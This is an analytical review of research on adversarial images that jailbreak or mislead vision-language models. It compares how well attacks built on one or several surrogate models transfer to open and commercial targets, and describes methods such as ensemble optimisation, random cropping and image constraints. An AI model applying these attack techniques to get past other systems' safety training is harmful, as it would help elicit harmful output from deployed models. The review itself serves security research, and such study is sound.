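| Two images, three surrogates, Type I only | 59% | 28% | 25% | 6% |

The paper's introduction gives success rates for two images, counting an attempt with both as one attack, as Zou and colleagues do. The rates depend even more on which types of answer count as successes. On InstructBLIP, the reported success rate is 33%, but only 6% of requests led to a direct harmful answer.

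Niu and colleagues conclude that "the more models are ensembled for training, the higher transferability we achieve". They claim that more surrogates help, but not that several are necessary. Their experiment could not have tested whether several are necessary, because it has no single-surrogate result for any of the four target models.

These results give little support even to the claim that more surrogates help. Adding the third surrogate raised success by 6, 1, 7 and 1 percentage points. With 100 requests, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two independent rates has a standard error of about 7. All four differences are positive, but they come from the same pair of images, so they are not independent evidence.

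Another set of results, labelled "Average", is lower still, at 42%, 21%, 30% and 19% for three surrogates. If these are mean success rates over two images, the three-surrogate images did worse on average than the one made with two surrogates. But one "Average" figure doesn't fit that reading. The single three-surrogate image produced Type II answers from MiniGPT-v2 for 11% of requests, so the mean over two images should be at least 5.5%, and the figure given is 1%. The label may instead refer to a blend of the two images, or the figures may contain an error.

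The three surrogates are also similar to one another. They all use the MiniGPT-4 design but have different language models: Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Llama 2. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. Averaging over such similar models may do little to remove the quirks they share.

Some of the target models are also related to the surrogates. MiniGPT-v2, which showed the largest gain, uses Llama 2, the language model that the third surrogate added to the ensemble. That gain might come from a better match with the target model rather than from a larger ensemble. Niu and colleagues would have needed results for each surrogate alone, and for a third surrogate unrelated to MiniGPT-v2, to separate the two explanations.

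### Objections to the result

Schaeffer and colleagues, whose own attacks on ensembles of eight VLMs generally failed to transfer, discuss the discrepancy in an appendix. They are not sure what explains it and offer five conjectures.

Two of these concern scoring. Under Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter standard, Type III answers, and probably many Type II answers, would not have counted. They also say that Niu and colleagues only checked whether answers opened with a stock refusal phrase, but Niu and colleagues' paper describes a different rule that treats irrelevant answers as failures. Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain the mismatch, though they say of the field in general that some papers misreport their methods in ways that only the code reveals.

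A third conjecture is that Niu and colleagues started from harmful pictures, such as a grenade, and then asked about related subjects. This might have inflated the results, since an answer that discusses the picture could count as a success. But the conjecture seems to fit a different experiment in the paper, which adds small changes to existing photographs. Niu and colleagues say that they started the unconstrained images from uniform grey and that the transfer experiment used a similar set-up.

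The objection about noise is stronger. Many of the differences between conditions are about 5 points, roughly half the size of the random swings that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in their own VLMs. This makes the comparison between two and three surrogates even less informative than the standard errors suggest.

The most serious problem is that Niu and colleagues do not report how often the target models complied with the same requests without an optimised image. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the roughly 25% reported for LLaVA is close to the rate at which their own VLMs, including LLaVA 1.5, complied without any attack. They also checked an example that Niu and colleagues present as a successful transfer to LLaVA, a request for a fake news story about a politician. LLaVA wrote a very similar story when they sent the request without an image.

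One example does not show that the other successes were spurious, and a 25% baseline would not account for the 59% on mPLUG-Owl2. But readers cannot estimate the missing baselines, because baselines vary too much between models and requests. With harmless images, Bailey and colleagues measured 4% compliance for their version of LLaVA, while Qi and colleagues measured 20% to 50% for MiniGPT-4, depending on the subject. The 59% on mPLUG-Owl2 could therefore reflect a strong attack, a permissive model, or both.

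## The forty-model study in which ensembles did not transfer

Unlike Niu and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how each VLM behaved before the attack. Their study, which appeared in 2024 and was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, covered more than 40 open models. Images optimised against eight VLMs at once worked no better on other VLMs than images optimised against one, unless the surrogates were almost copies of the target model. The researchers had expected the images to transfer, as adversarial strings and altered photographs had.

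### Models, requests and scoring

Most of the VLMs belong to Prismatic, a suite that other researchers built to compare design choices. Its models combine different vision encoders and language models but share the same training code, so researchers can change one part at a time. The 18 models that Schaeffer and colleagues added use newer language models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral.

The attack minimises the summed loss described earlier, with N = 1, 2 or 8. Each image had 512 × 512 pixels, and the researchers mention no limit on how far a pixel could move. They started from random noise or from a photograph, which made no difference. Three datasets supplied the harmful requests and the answers that the images should make likely:

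| Dataset | Pairs for optimisation | Pairs for testing | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 416 | 104 | A fixed formula that agrees and restates the request |
| Anthropic HHH | 416 | 104 | Hand-edited from conversations in which people provoked models |
| Generated | about 48,000 | about 12,000 | Written by Llama 3 for requests that Claude 3 Opus wrote on 51 topics |

Claude 3 Opus also acted as the judge. It rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. The percentages below are therefore average ratings, not attack success rates. If the rescaling was linear, 15% corresponds to a rating of 1.6 and 87.5% to 4.5. Two other automatic judges often disagreed with the researchers' reading of the answers, so the researchers left out those judges' scores.

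Claude also filtered the answers for the Generated dataset, keeping only those it rated 5. It may therefore give higher ratings to images that make a model imitate those answers. That could inflate the scores on the surrogates, but it would not explain why the images failed on other models.

The paper also reports the loss on the test pairs. The loss can be computed without a judge, but it misses equally harmful answers that are worded differently from the chosen one.

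### One surrogate, then eight

Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every image jailbroke its surrogate in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model was safety-trained. The jailbreaks usually worked on requests that weren't used in the optimisation. None of the images had a clear effect on any other VLM, even when the surrogate and target shared a vision encoder or a language model, and whichever dataset was used.

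Strong defences in the target models are unlikely to explain the failed transfer. The Prismatic models received no safety training as VLMs, and turning a language model into a VLM tends to weaken any safety training it already had. These models complied with a fair share of harmful requests before any attack, and the images did not noticeably raise that share.

The researchers then formed three ensembles of eight VLMs each and optimised one image against each ensemble. Each image jailbroke all eight of its surrogates on new requests but failed on every VLM outside its ensemble. Running the optimisation for much longer, up to 50,000 steps, did not change this.

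Jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, and the final loss was about the same. If the eight models had required conflicting changes to the image, progress should have been slower or the final loss higher. Apparently one image can contain something that works on each of the eight models but nothing that works on a ninth.

This is direct evidence against the claim that attacks transfer if they use enough surrogates, at least for ensembles of eight. It also counts against the claim that more surrogates help, because one surrogate and eight gave about the same result. Nearly all the surrogates and target models came from the same suite. That should have helped the attacker, which weakens the objection that the surrogates were too uniform.

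The experiment does not support the claim that several surrogates are necessary, since using several did not work either. Random swings of about ten points could also have hidden a small, consistent benefit from extra surrogates.

### Transfer between close relatives

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for the easiest conditions for transfer. They took four Prismatic VLMs with the same encoder, the same language model and a connector that started from the same random weights. The first was trained on the data used for LLaVA 1.5, and the other three on that data plus one or two more datasets. An image optimised with the first model as the only surrogate transferred partially to the other three. It raised the average rating on those models from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the surrogate.

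The second test compared one-stage and two-stage training. Developers often train the connector alone first, with the language model frozen, and then train both together. Prismatic's developers had found that training both together from the start works equally well. An image optimised against a one-stage VLM had no visible effect on its two-stage counterpart, even though the two models started from identical parts.

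To see why one small difference mattered so much more than the other, the researchers followed a single model through its training. They optimised an image against the model after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and tried it on the same model after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs. The effect faded steadily with ordinary further training on the same data, and most of it was gone by the third epoch. The rating was then about 40%, against a baseline of about 30%, a difference within the usual noise.

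In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues grouped these nine models: the one-epoch model, its four later checkpoints, the three versions with extra data, and the two-stage version. They set one model aside as the target and attacked one, two or all eight of the others. For eight of the nine targets, the ratings rose as they added surrogates and came close to the maximum with all eight. The attacks still did not transfer to the two-stage model.

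The improvement in transfer from two surrogates to eight is the study's best evidence that more surrogates help. The researchers had chosen each pair to be as close to the target model as possible, so the added surrogates were mostly less closely related to it, and a better match with the target cannot easily explain the improvement. The step from one surrogate to two is harder to interpret, because the closest available surrogate may have changed along with the number.

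The set-up was very favourable, though. When the target was the model at 1.5 epochs, the ensemble contained the same model at 1.25 epochs and at 2 epochs. When the target had trained on both extra datasets, the ensemble contained a model trained on each of them separately. An image that works on both sides of a model's training path is likely to work in between. (The three-epoch model had no later checkpoint in the ensemble, so this cannot account for every success.)

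The published results also come from different datasets, AdvBench for the ensembles that failed and the much larger Generated dataset for the close relatives. The dataset probably does not explain the contrast, since it made no difference to attacks on single VLMs, but testing an unrelated ensemble on the Generated data would have shown whether it does.

The two-stage model is the most informative of the nine. The amount of training cannot explain why the ensemble attack failed on it, because the attack did transfer to the three-epoch model. Unlike the two-stage model, however, all eight surrogates had trained their connector in one stage. As in the earlier illustration, averaging cannot remove a quirk that all the surrogates share. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise conclude that how visual information enters the language model is critical for transfer.

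*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, supports this. It compared how pairs of VLMs represent the same images at different depths. Just after the connector, no pair had similar representations. By the last layer of the language model, the representations had become similar in VLMs built on the same language model.

### Who has close relatives of the target model?

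An attacker can use the nine-model result only with surrogates that differ from the target model in about one detail of training. Nobody outside the company has the earlier and later checkpoints of a hidden commercial VLM, and outsiders usually don't know its encoder or how its connector was trained. They can get open VLMs of broadly similar design, but the study's other three ensembles were made up of such models and did not transfer.

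A more realistic case is a company that adapts an open VLM to its own purposes and keeps the new weights private. The attacker has the original model and could train further variants of it, but a plain attack may still fail on the company's version. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the nine-model result and report that ordinary image jailbreaks of the open model Qwen2-VL rarely work on its fine-tuned versions. They had to simulate a set of related models to make their attack transfer.

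It is also hard to say which models count as relatives. Schaeffer and colleagues call them "highly similar" but acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of the term. Without one, the explanation risks becoming circular, with models counted as similar because images transfer between them. For example, the two-stage model has the same parts and starting weights as the one-stage model and looks as similar to it as any of the others do, so only the failed attack marks it as different.

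Other researchers have since tried to measure similarity directly, mostly in language models without vision. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 model in several ways and compared the internal vectors that each version computed for the same text. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 between any two versions and below 0.05 between independently developed models. They then attacked these models with optimised vectors fed into the network in place of words. Many attacks transferred at full strength between the fine-tuned versions but had little effect across independent models.

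Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, used a different measure on 20 text-only models. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the other prompts that each model represents most similarly to it, then measured how much two models' lists overlapped. The more the lists overlapped, the better a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No pair with a high overlap had weak transfer by this measure, but some pairs with a low overlap had strong transfer. For text jailbreaks, similarity seems to be enough for transfer but not required.

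These measures do not help an attacker choose surrogates for a hidden model, because computing them requires the internal vectors of both the surrogate and the target. An attacker who can query the target might instead make a surrogate more similar to it. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, and jailbreaks built on the imitator then transferred better. It is unclear whether this would work for image jailbreaks, because a surrogate might imitate a VLM's answers without reproducing its connector.

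### Are there too many possible images?

Schaeffer and colleagues offer a conjecture about why images transferred so much worse than text: the optimisation has too many degrees of freedom. The adversarial strings of Zou and colleagues had 20 tokens, and vocabularies contain at most about 160,000 tokens. That allows up to

160,000²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴

different strings. An image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour channels has 786,432 values, each with 256 possible levels, which gives

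256^786,432 ≈ 10^1,894,000

different images. (The paper rounds these figures to 10^100 and 10^2,000,000.)

With so many candidates, an enormous number of images will jailbreak any one model, and gradient descent finds one of them. Nothing makes it likely that this image also works on another model. Requiring the image to work on seven more models rules out some candidates but leaves plenty. This would explain why each VLM was so easy to jailbreak on its own, and why jailbreaking eight together took no longer than jailbreaking one. The researchers infer that ensembles alone are unlikely to constrain the image enough. They suggest that reliable transfer may need better constraints, regularisation (a penalty that discourages some kinds of image) or a better optimisation method.

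One observation seems to count against the conjecture. The images had as much freedom with respect to requests as with respect to models, yet they worked on new requests. Sample size may explain the difference, since each image had to fit hundreds or thousands of requests but at most eight models. If so, the conjecture could still be right, and ensembles might work with several hundred varied surrogates, though nobody in these experiments had that many VLMs.

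The number of possible images is still a poor guide to transfer. Shrinking the image to 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers and vision encoders, leaves 150,528 values and about 10^362,500 possible images. The 2026 benchmark of classifier attacks limited changes to 16 levels in either direction, which allows at most 33 options per value and up to about 10^229,000 images. That is far more than the number of strings, yet attacks on image classifiers transferred well under the 16-level limit, in some cases more than 90% of the time from one surrogate.

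Failures also occur when a model can distinguish far fewer pictures. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a VLM without the usual kind of connector. It converts each picture into 1,024 tokens, which it processes like text. By the paper's figures, each token takes one of at most 16,384 values, so Chameleon can distinguish no more than about 10^4,300 pictures.

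This conversion blocks the gradient, so Rando and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation during the optimisation. Images made with one version of the approximation stopped working, even on the surrogate, once the normal conversion was restored, so they are a poor test of transfer. Images made with the other version, one for each request, still jailbroke the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon for 47.5% of requests. They succeeded for none on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon. They succeeded for 10.0% on a version of LLaVA, compared with 8.8% with no attack, a difference of one request in 80.

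| What the attacker can vary | Possible inputs | Transfer to other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| String of 20 tokens | up to 10^104 | Often, but unreliable |
| Picture as Chameleon represents it | up to 10^4,300 | None found on the larger Chameleon |
| 224 × 224 image, changes of at most 16 levels | up to 10^229,000 | Often, between image classifiers |
| 512 × 512 image, no limit | 10^1,894,000 | Only between closely related VLMs |

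Transfer does not get steadily worse down the table, as it would if the number of degrees of freedom determined it. The comparison is rough, since changing a classifier's label is a different and probably easier task than jailbreaking a VLM. But the nine-model experiment, which holds the task fixed, supports the same conclusion. Its images had as many degrees of freedom as the ones that failed, yet they transferred almost perfectly with eight close relatives as surrogates.

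In another counterexample, Gupta and colleagues optimised the vectors that come out of the connector instead of the picture, and these attacks did transfer between VLMs. A typical model with 7 billion parameters turns a picture into at least 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or more than a million values, so the attack probably had more freedom than one on the pixels. It can't be used against a hidden model, which accepts only pictures and text. But the result suggests that where an attack enters the model matters more than how many inputs are possible.

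A weaker form of the conjecture remains plausible. Transfer may depend on which images the optimisation can reach, and in particular on how many of them rely on quirks of the surrogate. Random resizing, for example, hardly reduces the number of possible images, but it improved transfer between classifiers. Cui and colleagues later tested this idea with UltraBreak, which transferred much less when they removed its constraints on the image.

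### How far the negative result reaches

Of the 30 VLMs that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked individually, 28 follow the Prismatic design, and the other two are DeepSeek-VL and Qwen-VL-Chat. If something about Prismatic's connectors makes images transfer badly, the study's findings might not apply to VLMs in general. Rando and colleagues' results make this less likely because Chameleon is built quite differently, but they used only one surrogate and two target models. The larger Chameleon was also a very hard target. It refused 98.8% of the harmful requests without any attack, and the Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too.

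The resistance to transfer seems to be specific to images, or at least to images made as they were in this study, because some text attacks do transfer between VLMs. Gupta and colleagues optimised strings of text against pairs of Prismatic VLMs and tried them on 14 others. A single string could succeed on anywhere from none to all of the requests, depending on the target model, and the strings seemed to transfer better between VLMs with the same language model. Rando and colleagues optimised a string on the smaller Chameleon alone, and it raised success on LLaVA from 8.8% to 41.3%. With another string, optimised on more requests, success was 7.5%.

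Schaeffer and colleagues varied the models, the datasets and the starting image, but they used one standard loss throughout and describe none of the image transformations that had improved single-surrogate attacks on classifiers. They say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and that their findings "might have been significantly different" with another way of optimising the images. They also say they are not claiming that no transferable image attacks on VLMs exist.

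## Ensembles of image encoders against commercial models

Optimising images against eight surrogates barely helped Schaeffer and colleagues jailbreak unrelated VLMs. Recognition attacks, which change only how a model describes an image, transfer much better. Images optimised against a few open encoders now mislead leading commercial models in more than half of trials, and the success rate usually rises as attackers add encoders. This is the strongest evidence that more surrogates help.

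### Pulling one image towards another

The attacker starts with two pictures. One is an ordinary photograph, which the finished image must still resemble. The other, the goal image, shows what the target model should report instead. Write fₖ(x) for the vector that encoder k computes from image x, and g for the goal image. With N encoders, the attack looks for the x that maximises

(1/N) Σₖ cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(g)),

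usually under the limit of 16 steps per colour value used in the classifier benchmark. This is the ensemble objective again, with each surrogate's loss equal to minus the cosine. A judge, normally another language model, then compares the target model's description of the altered photograph with its description of the goal image.

The attack needs no connector or language model, so each surrogate takes less compute to run than a whole VLM. It also avoids the connector, which seemed to block image jailbreaks.

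*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test on commercial systems. Its images led Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to give a wrong description 22% of the time, compared with 26% for Bing Chat and 86% for the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot. The accompanying code release, *Attack Bard* (2023), also reports a rate of 45% for GPT-4 and a baseline of 0% for Bard without an attack. A second method in the release, based on text descriptions instead of image vectors, reached only 10% on Bard.

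### From one surrogate to 64

Most ensembles of that period had only a few members. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Liu and colleagues of 2016, used ensembles of 1 to 64 models, drawn at random from 64 open image classifiers ranging from AlexNet to recent transformers. They optimised 100 photographs towards each of five labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), changing each colour value by at most 8 steps. They then tested the images on seven other classifiers, chosen to differ in design from the surrogates.

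The success rates roughly followed

ASR = α log T + C.

Since log 1 = 0, C is the fitted success rate with one surrogate. The slope α determines how much adding surrogates helps, and every doubling of T adds the same amount, α log 2. Suppose C is 10% and a doubling adds 8 points. Success is then 18% with two surrogates, 26% with four and 58% with 64. The last 32 surrogates together add 8 points, the same as the second surrogate alone.

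The paper's text gives no value for α, but it reports that scaling improved success by more than 30% on ordinary classifiers and by more than 70% on a defence that first removes noise from the image. If these are percentage points gained between one surrogate and 64 (six doublings), each doubling added at least 5 points in the first case and about 12 in the second. Liu and colleagues describe the convergence as exponential, but the fitted rule means that an attacker needs exponentially more surrogates for equal gains.

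The rule can hold only over a limited range because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Untargeted attacks reached 100% so easily that the researchers cut the limit to 2 steps per colour value to see any slope.

The gains also depended on the optimiser. When the researchers simply averaged the gradients with momentum, the gradients of a large ensemble increasingly cancelled out and the optimisation stalled. Success still rose with T, but more slowly than with methods that favour directions common to the surrogates' gradients. An attacker who adds surrogates but only averages their gradients with momentum may therefore see much less benefit than the main results suggest.

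The paper also has a theorem, similar to one by Yao and colleagues, that the transferability error shrinks in proportion to 1/T if the surrogates are drawn independently from one population. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that open models trained on ImageNet do not meet this condition, so only the experiments support the logarithmic rule.

At small T, success varied widely depending on which models the researchers drew. They take this to mean that the rule describes an average over many possible ensembles. But an attacker doesn't have to choose at random, and a single well-chosen surrogate could have a success rate far above the fitted C.

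Larger random ensembles are also more likely to include a model that closely resembles the target. If the pool of 64 contains one such model, a random ensemble of T surrogates includes it with probability T/64, which is 2% for one surrogate and 50% for 32. Part of the rise could therefore come from including a similar model rather than from using more surrogates. Among individual target classifiers, the paper lists the highest rates for ResNeXt-50, a variant of the ResNet design, and the pool contained five ResNets.

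A positive slope supports the claim that more surrogates help. Whether several are necessary depends on C, the height at which the line starts, which the slope does not determine. Liu and colleagues found a low C when they tried the same images on three open VLMs, but the surrogates there were ImageNet classifiers, which are quite unlike a VLM's encoder.

### Twelve encoders against commercial models

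For commercial targets, Liu and colleagues replaced the classifiers with 12 open encoders, mostly versions of CLIP. They counted any description that mentioned the chosen object as a success. The success rate again rose with the number of surrogates. The table gives the average rate over the five labels, with the lowest and highest rates for individual labels in brackets.

| Target model | Changes of at most 8 | Changes of at most 16 |
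| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 47% (22–58%) | 86% (52–99%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% (23–68%) | 86% (55–99%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% (18–56%) | 73% (42–91%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% (16–40%) | 78% (50–92%) |
| Hunyuan | 47% (23–59%) | 84% (53–95%) |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% (28–75%) | 86% (54–98%) |

The paper's headline figure of over 90% on GPT-4o holds for cats, ships and birds, but not for deer (89%) or cars (52%). Doubling the permitted change to the image added 29 to 46 percentage points, probably far more than doubling the ensemble again would have. Comparing a small ensemble with a large one is therefore of little use unless both had the same limit on that change.

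### Random crops

A few months later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) achieved similar rates with only three encoders, all versions of CLIP. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* introduced their method, M-Attack. At each step, it takes a random crop of the altered photograph, enlarges it to full size and moves the crop's vector towards that of the goal image or a crop of the goal image. This forces every region of the photograph to carry some of the goal image's content.

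| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttackVLM | 1 | 2% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| SSA-CWA | several | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| AnyAttack | several | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | 3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

SSA-CWA is the optimiser that achieved the 22% success rate on Bard, and Liu and colleagues also used it in their scaling study. Its low rates here show that an ensemble is not enough. When Li and colleagues matched whole images without cropping the photograph, most attacks failed even though the altered image ended up closer to the goal image, as measured by the surrogates. This is what one would expect if the attacks overfit to the surrogates.

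FOA-Attack later built on M-Attack by also matching the vectors of individual image regions and adjusting the weight of each surrogate during the optimisation. Both appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) independently reported in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* that targeted recognition attacks transfer to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

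### Which encoders to include

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), has the clearest evidence that the choice of surrogates matters as well as how many there are. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, averages gradients over ten crops per step and adds images similar to the goal image. They also chose its surrogates more carefully.

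They first optimised images on each of ten encoders and measured how close the results came to the goal image in the other nine. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.29 to 0.40. They dropped the largest DINOv2 model (an encoder trained without captions) and BLIP-2 for poor transfer, although one version of CLIP that they kept had scored slightly below BLIP-2.

Next they compared pairs of encoders. Most of these encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches before processing it, and the pairs differed mainly in patch size.

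| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Four CLIP encoders, mixed patches | 99% | 67% | 97% |

Attacks using two surrogates had success rates from 5% to 70% on Claude 3.7, depending on the pair. The pair that worked best on Claude worked worst on the other two models. A researcher who had tried only the pair with 5% success might have concluded that Claude was resistant and that a larger ensemble was necessary.

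The four-encoder set did about as well as the best pair for each target model. It scored 3 points higher on GPT-4o, 5 points higher on Gemini and 3 points lower on Claude, which are small differences for tests on 100 images. Its main benefit is that the attacker does not need to know which pair suits the target. This may be much of the value of an ensemble when the target model is hidden.

Zhao and colleagues did not test the four-encoder set with the dropped encoders added back, so the gain from dropping them is unknown. They did test other sets, and the results on more recent models suggest that including an encoder unlike the others can still help. The five-encoder set below has three CLIP encoders, a medium-sized DINOv2 model and the small open VLM InternVL3-1B. The six-encoder set adds the same DINOv2 model and InternVL3-1B to the original four encoders.

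| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Grok 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-Attack | 3 | 24% | 40% | 40% | 88% | 85% | 95% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 76% | 60% | 61% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 5 | 81% | 74% | 62% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 6 | 83% | 73% | 75% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Going from four encoders to six raised success on the three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points. I would treat these gains with caution because other tables in the paper give different results for what appear to be the same settings with four encoders. They report 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra instead of 60%, and 58% and 72% on GPT-6 Luna instead of 76%. Success rose on all three models, but the smaller gains could be noise.

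The improvement from M-Attack to M-Attack-V2 is better supported, since it also appears in a test on 1,000 image pairs, where results rose from 28% to 53% on GPT-6 Astra and from 32% to 61% on GPT-6 Luna. Most of the improvement probably comes from the new optimisation, not the fourth encoder. Using one crop per step instead of ten lowered results by 11 points on GPT-6 Astra and 14 on GPT-6 Luna, about as much as the two extra encoders raised them.

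Averaging over crops resembles averaging over surrogates. The gradients from two successive crops in M-Attack are almost at right angles, even when the crops overlap heavily, so most of each gradient is specific to its crop. Zhao and colleagues show that the variance of an average over K crops is at most σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K, where σ² is the variance for one crop and ρ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts. Adding crops shrinks the first term but not the second, just as adding surrogates could not cancel a bias they all shared.

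Choosing encoders by hand becomes impractical when the pool is large. X-Transfer, an attack from 2025, automates the choice by repeatedly selecting a few suitable surrogates from the pool. It therefore gets some of the variety of a large ensemble without computing every member's gradient at every step.

### The same ensemble for every method

Newer attacks often use larger ensembles, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked what caused the improvement in their own method, PRAF-Attack. It matches vectors from the encoders' middle layers as well as the last, and moves from a coarse version of the goal image to a detailed one. Its five surrogates are InternVL3-1B, a DINOv2 model and three versions of CLIP.

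The researchers also added the two non-CLIP surrogates to three older attacks and tested all the attacks on six open VLMs with 1,000 image pairs. InternVL3-78B has its own columns because it is a much larger model from the same family as one of the added surrogates.

| Attack | Five other VLMs, original surrogates | Five other VLMs, two added | InternVL3-78B, original surrogates | InternVL3-78B, two added |
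| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-Attack | 59.0% | 68.5% | 43.1% | 66.1% |
| FOA-Attack | 62.9% | 73.6% | 48.2% | 67.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 76.2% | 79.2% | 65.3% | 76.2% |
| PRAF-Attack | – | 88.0% | – | 86.1% |

Adding surrogates improved all three older attacks on all six target models. Because this test used 1,000 pairs per model, it is better evidence than the GPT-6 results that more surrogates help when the method stays the same. The gains were largest on InternVL3-78B, at 11 to 23 points, which suggests that similarity between the surrogates and the target explains part of the improvement. It cannot explain all of it, because Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA also became easier to attack.

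On InternVL3-78B, M-Attack with the added surrogates did about as well as M-Attack-V2 without them, but on the five other VLMs it did worse. Even with them, none of the three older attacks matched PRAF-Attack. M-Attack-V2, the strongest of the three, gained the least from the added surrogates. This may be partly because a stronger attack has less room to improve, but it also fits the pattern in image classifiers, where better optimisation and more surrogates could each partly replace the other.

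PRAF-Attack succeeded 92.5% of the time on GPT-4o, 60.8% on GPT-5.4, 70.2% on Gemini 3.1 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. These figures depend heavily on the judge's threshold. Wang and colleagues counted a success when the two descriptions had a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Li and colleagues had used 0.3. M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o was 95% in its own paper but 68.1% in this one, though the goal images also differed. With a threshold of 0.6 the rate drops to 47.8%, and with 0.9 to 6.4%. AnyAttack's rate on GPT-4o fell from 42% to 0.9% in the new test.

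Whether a large ensemble suffices depends on what counts as success. Several encoders are usually enough to make a commercial model misidentify the general subject of an image, but seldom enough to make it describe the target image almost exactly.

### Where the curve starts

Single-surrogate attacks perform very poorly in most of these papers. AttackVLM, with one CLIP encoder, never exceeded a 5% success rate on the six recent commercial models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Chain of Attack, which Wang and colleagues list as using a single surrogate, succeeded on none of the commercial models in their study. These results do not by themselves prove that several surrogates are necessary.

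But these attacks also lack the techniques that made the newer ones work, and some ensembles without those techniques did just as badly. AdvDiffVLM, a diffusion-based attack that uses an ensemble, reached 2% on GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' test, the same as AttackVLM. Zhao and colleagues tested another method, SGHA-Attack, which scored at most 2% with one encoder and at most 4% with three.

The most relevant evidence is an ablation in the M-Attack paper that keeps the crops but removes the ensemble. Li and colleagues report "a 40% reduction" in success without saying whether this is relative or in percentage points. The difference is small for GPT-4o, where success would fall from 95% to 57% if the reduction is relative and to 55% if it is in percentage points. On Claude 3.5, the full attack succeeded only 29% of the time, so the reduction could only be relative, which would leave about 17%.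 If the reduction applies evenly across the target models, one encoder misled GPT-4o in more than half of trials.

That would show that the ensemble greatly helped recognition attacks on GPT-4o but wasn't necessary. The single-encoder baseline is less clear for the GPT-6 models, because Zhao and colleagues report no single-encoder version of M-Attack-V2. Direct comparisons of different numbers of surrogates, such as O-Attack's comparison of one to four, are rare.

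## UltraBreak: a universal image jailbreak trained on one model

Adding encoders helped recognition attacks, but image jailbreaks had not transferred reliably, whether they were trained on one surrogate or eight. UltraBreak, which Cui and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, is meant to produce a universal image trained on one surrogate that transfers to other models. On the project's web page, they conclude that "A single surrogate is sufficient."

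The attack also changes the text by putting each request into fixed wording that pushes the model to comply. On some models this wording works very well by itself, so the strength of the support for the conclusion depends on how much of the success comes from the image.

### Constraints on the image

UltraBreak restricts which images the optimisation can produce. At each iteration it shifts, rotates and rescales the image by random amounts, places it on a blank background, and computes the gradient through this altered copy. Random resizing played a similar role in attacks on classifiers. UltraBreak also compresses the pixel values into a narrower range so that the image relies less on extreme values.

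The last constraint is a penalty on total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ √[(xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²],

where xᵢ,ⱼ is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. A pixel that differs by 0.3 from the one below it and by 0.4 from the one to its right adds 0.5 to the sum. Suppose that a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, consists of noise of about that strength. Its total variation is then roughly 25,000. An image with a black left half and a white right half has a much stronger contrast, but only along one line, so its total variation is about 223. The penalty therefore discourages speckle while allowing large shapes with sharp edges.

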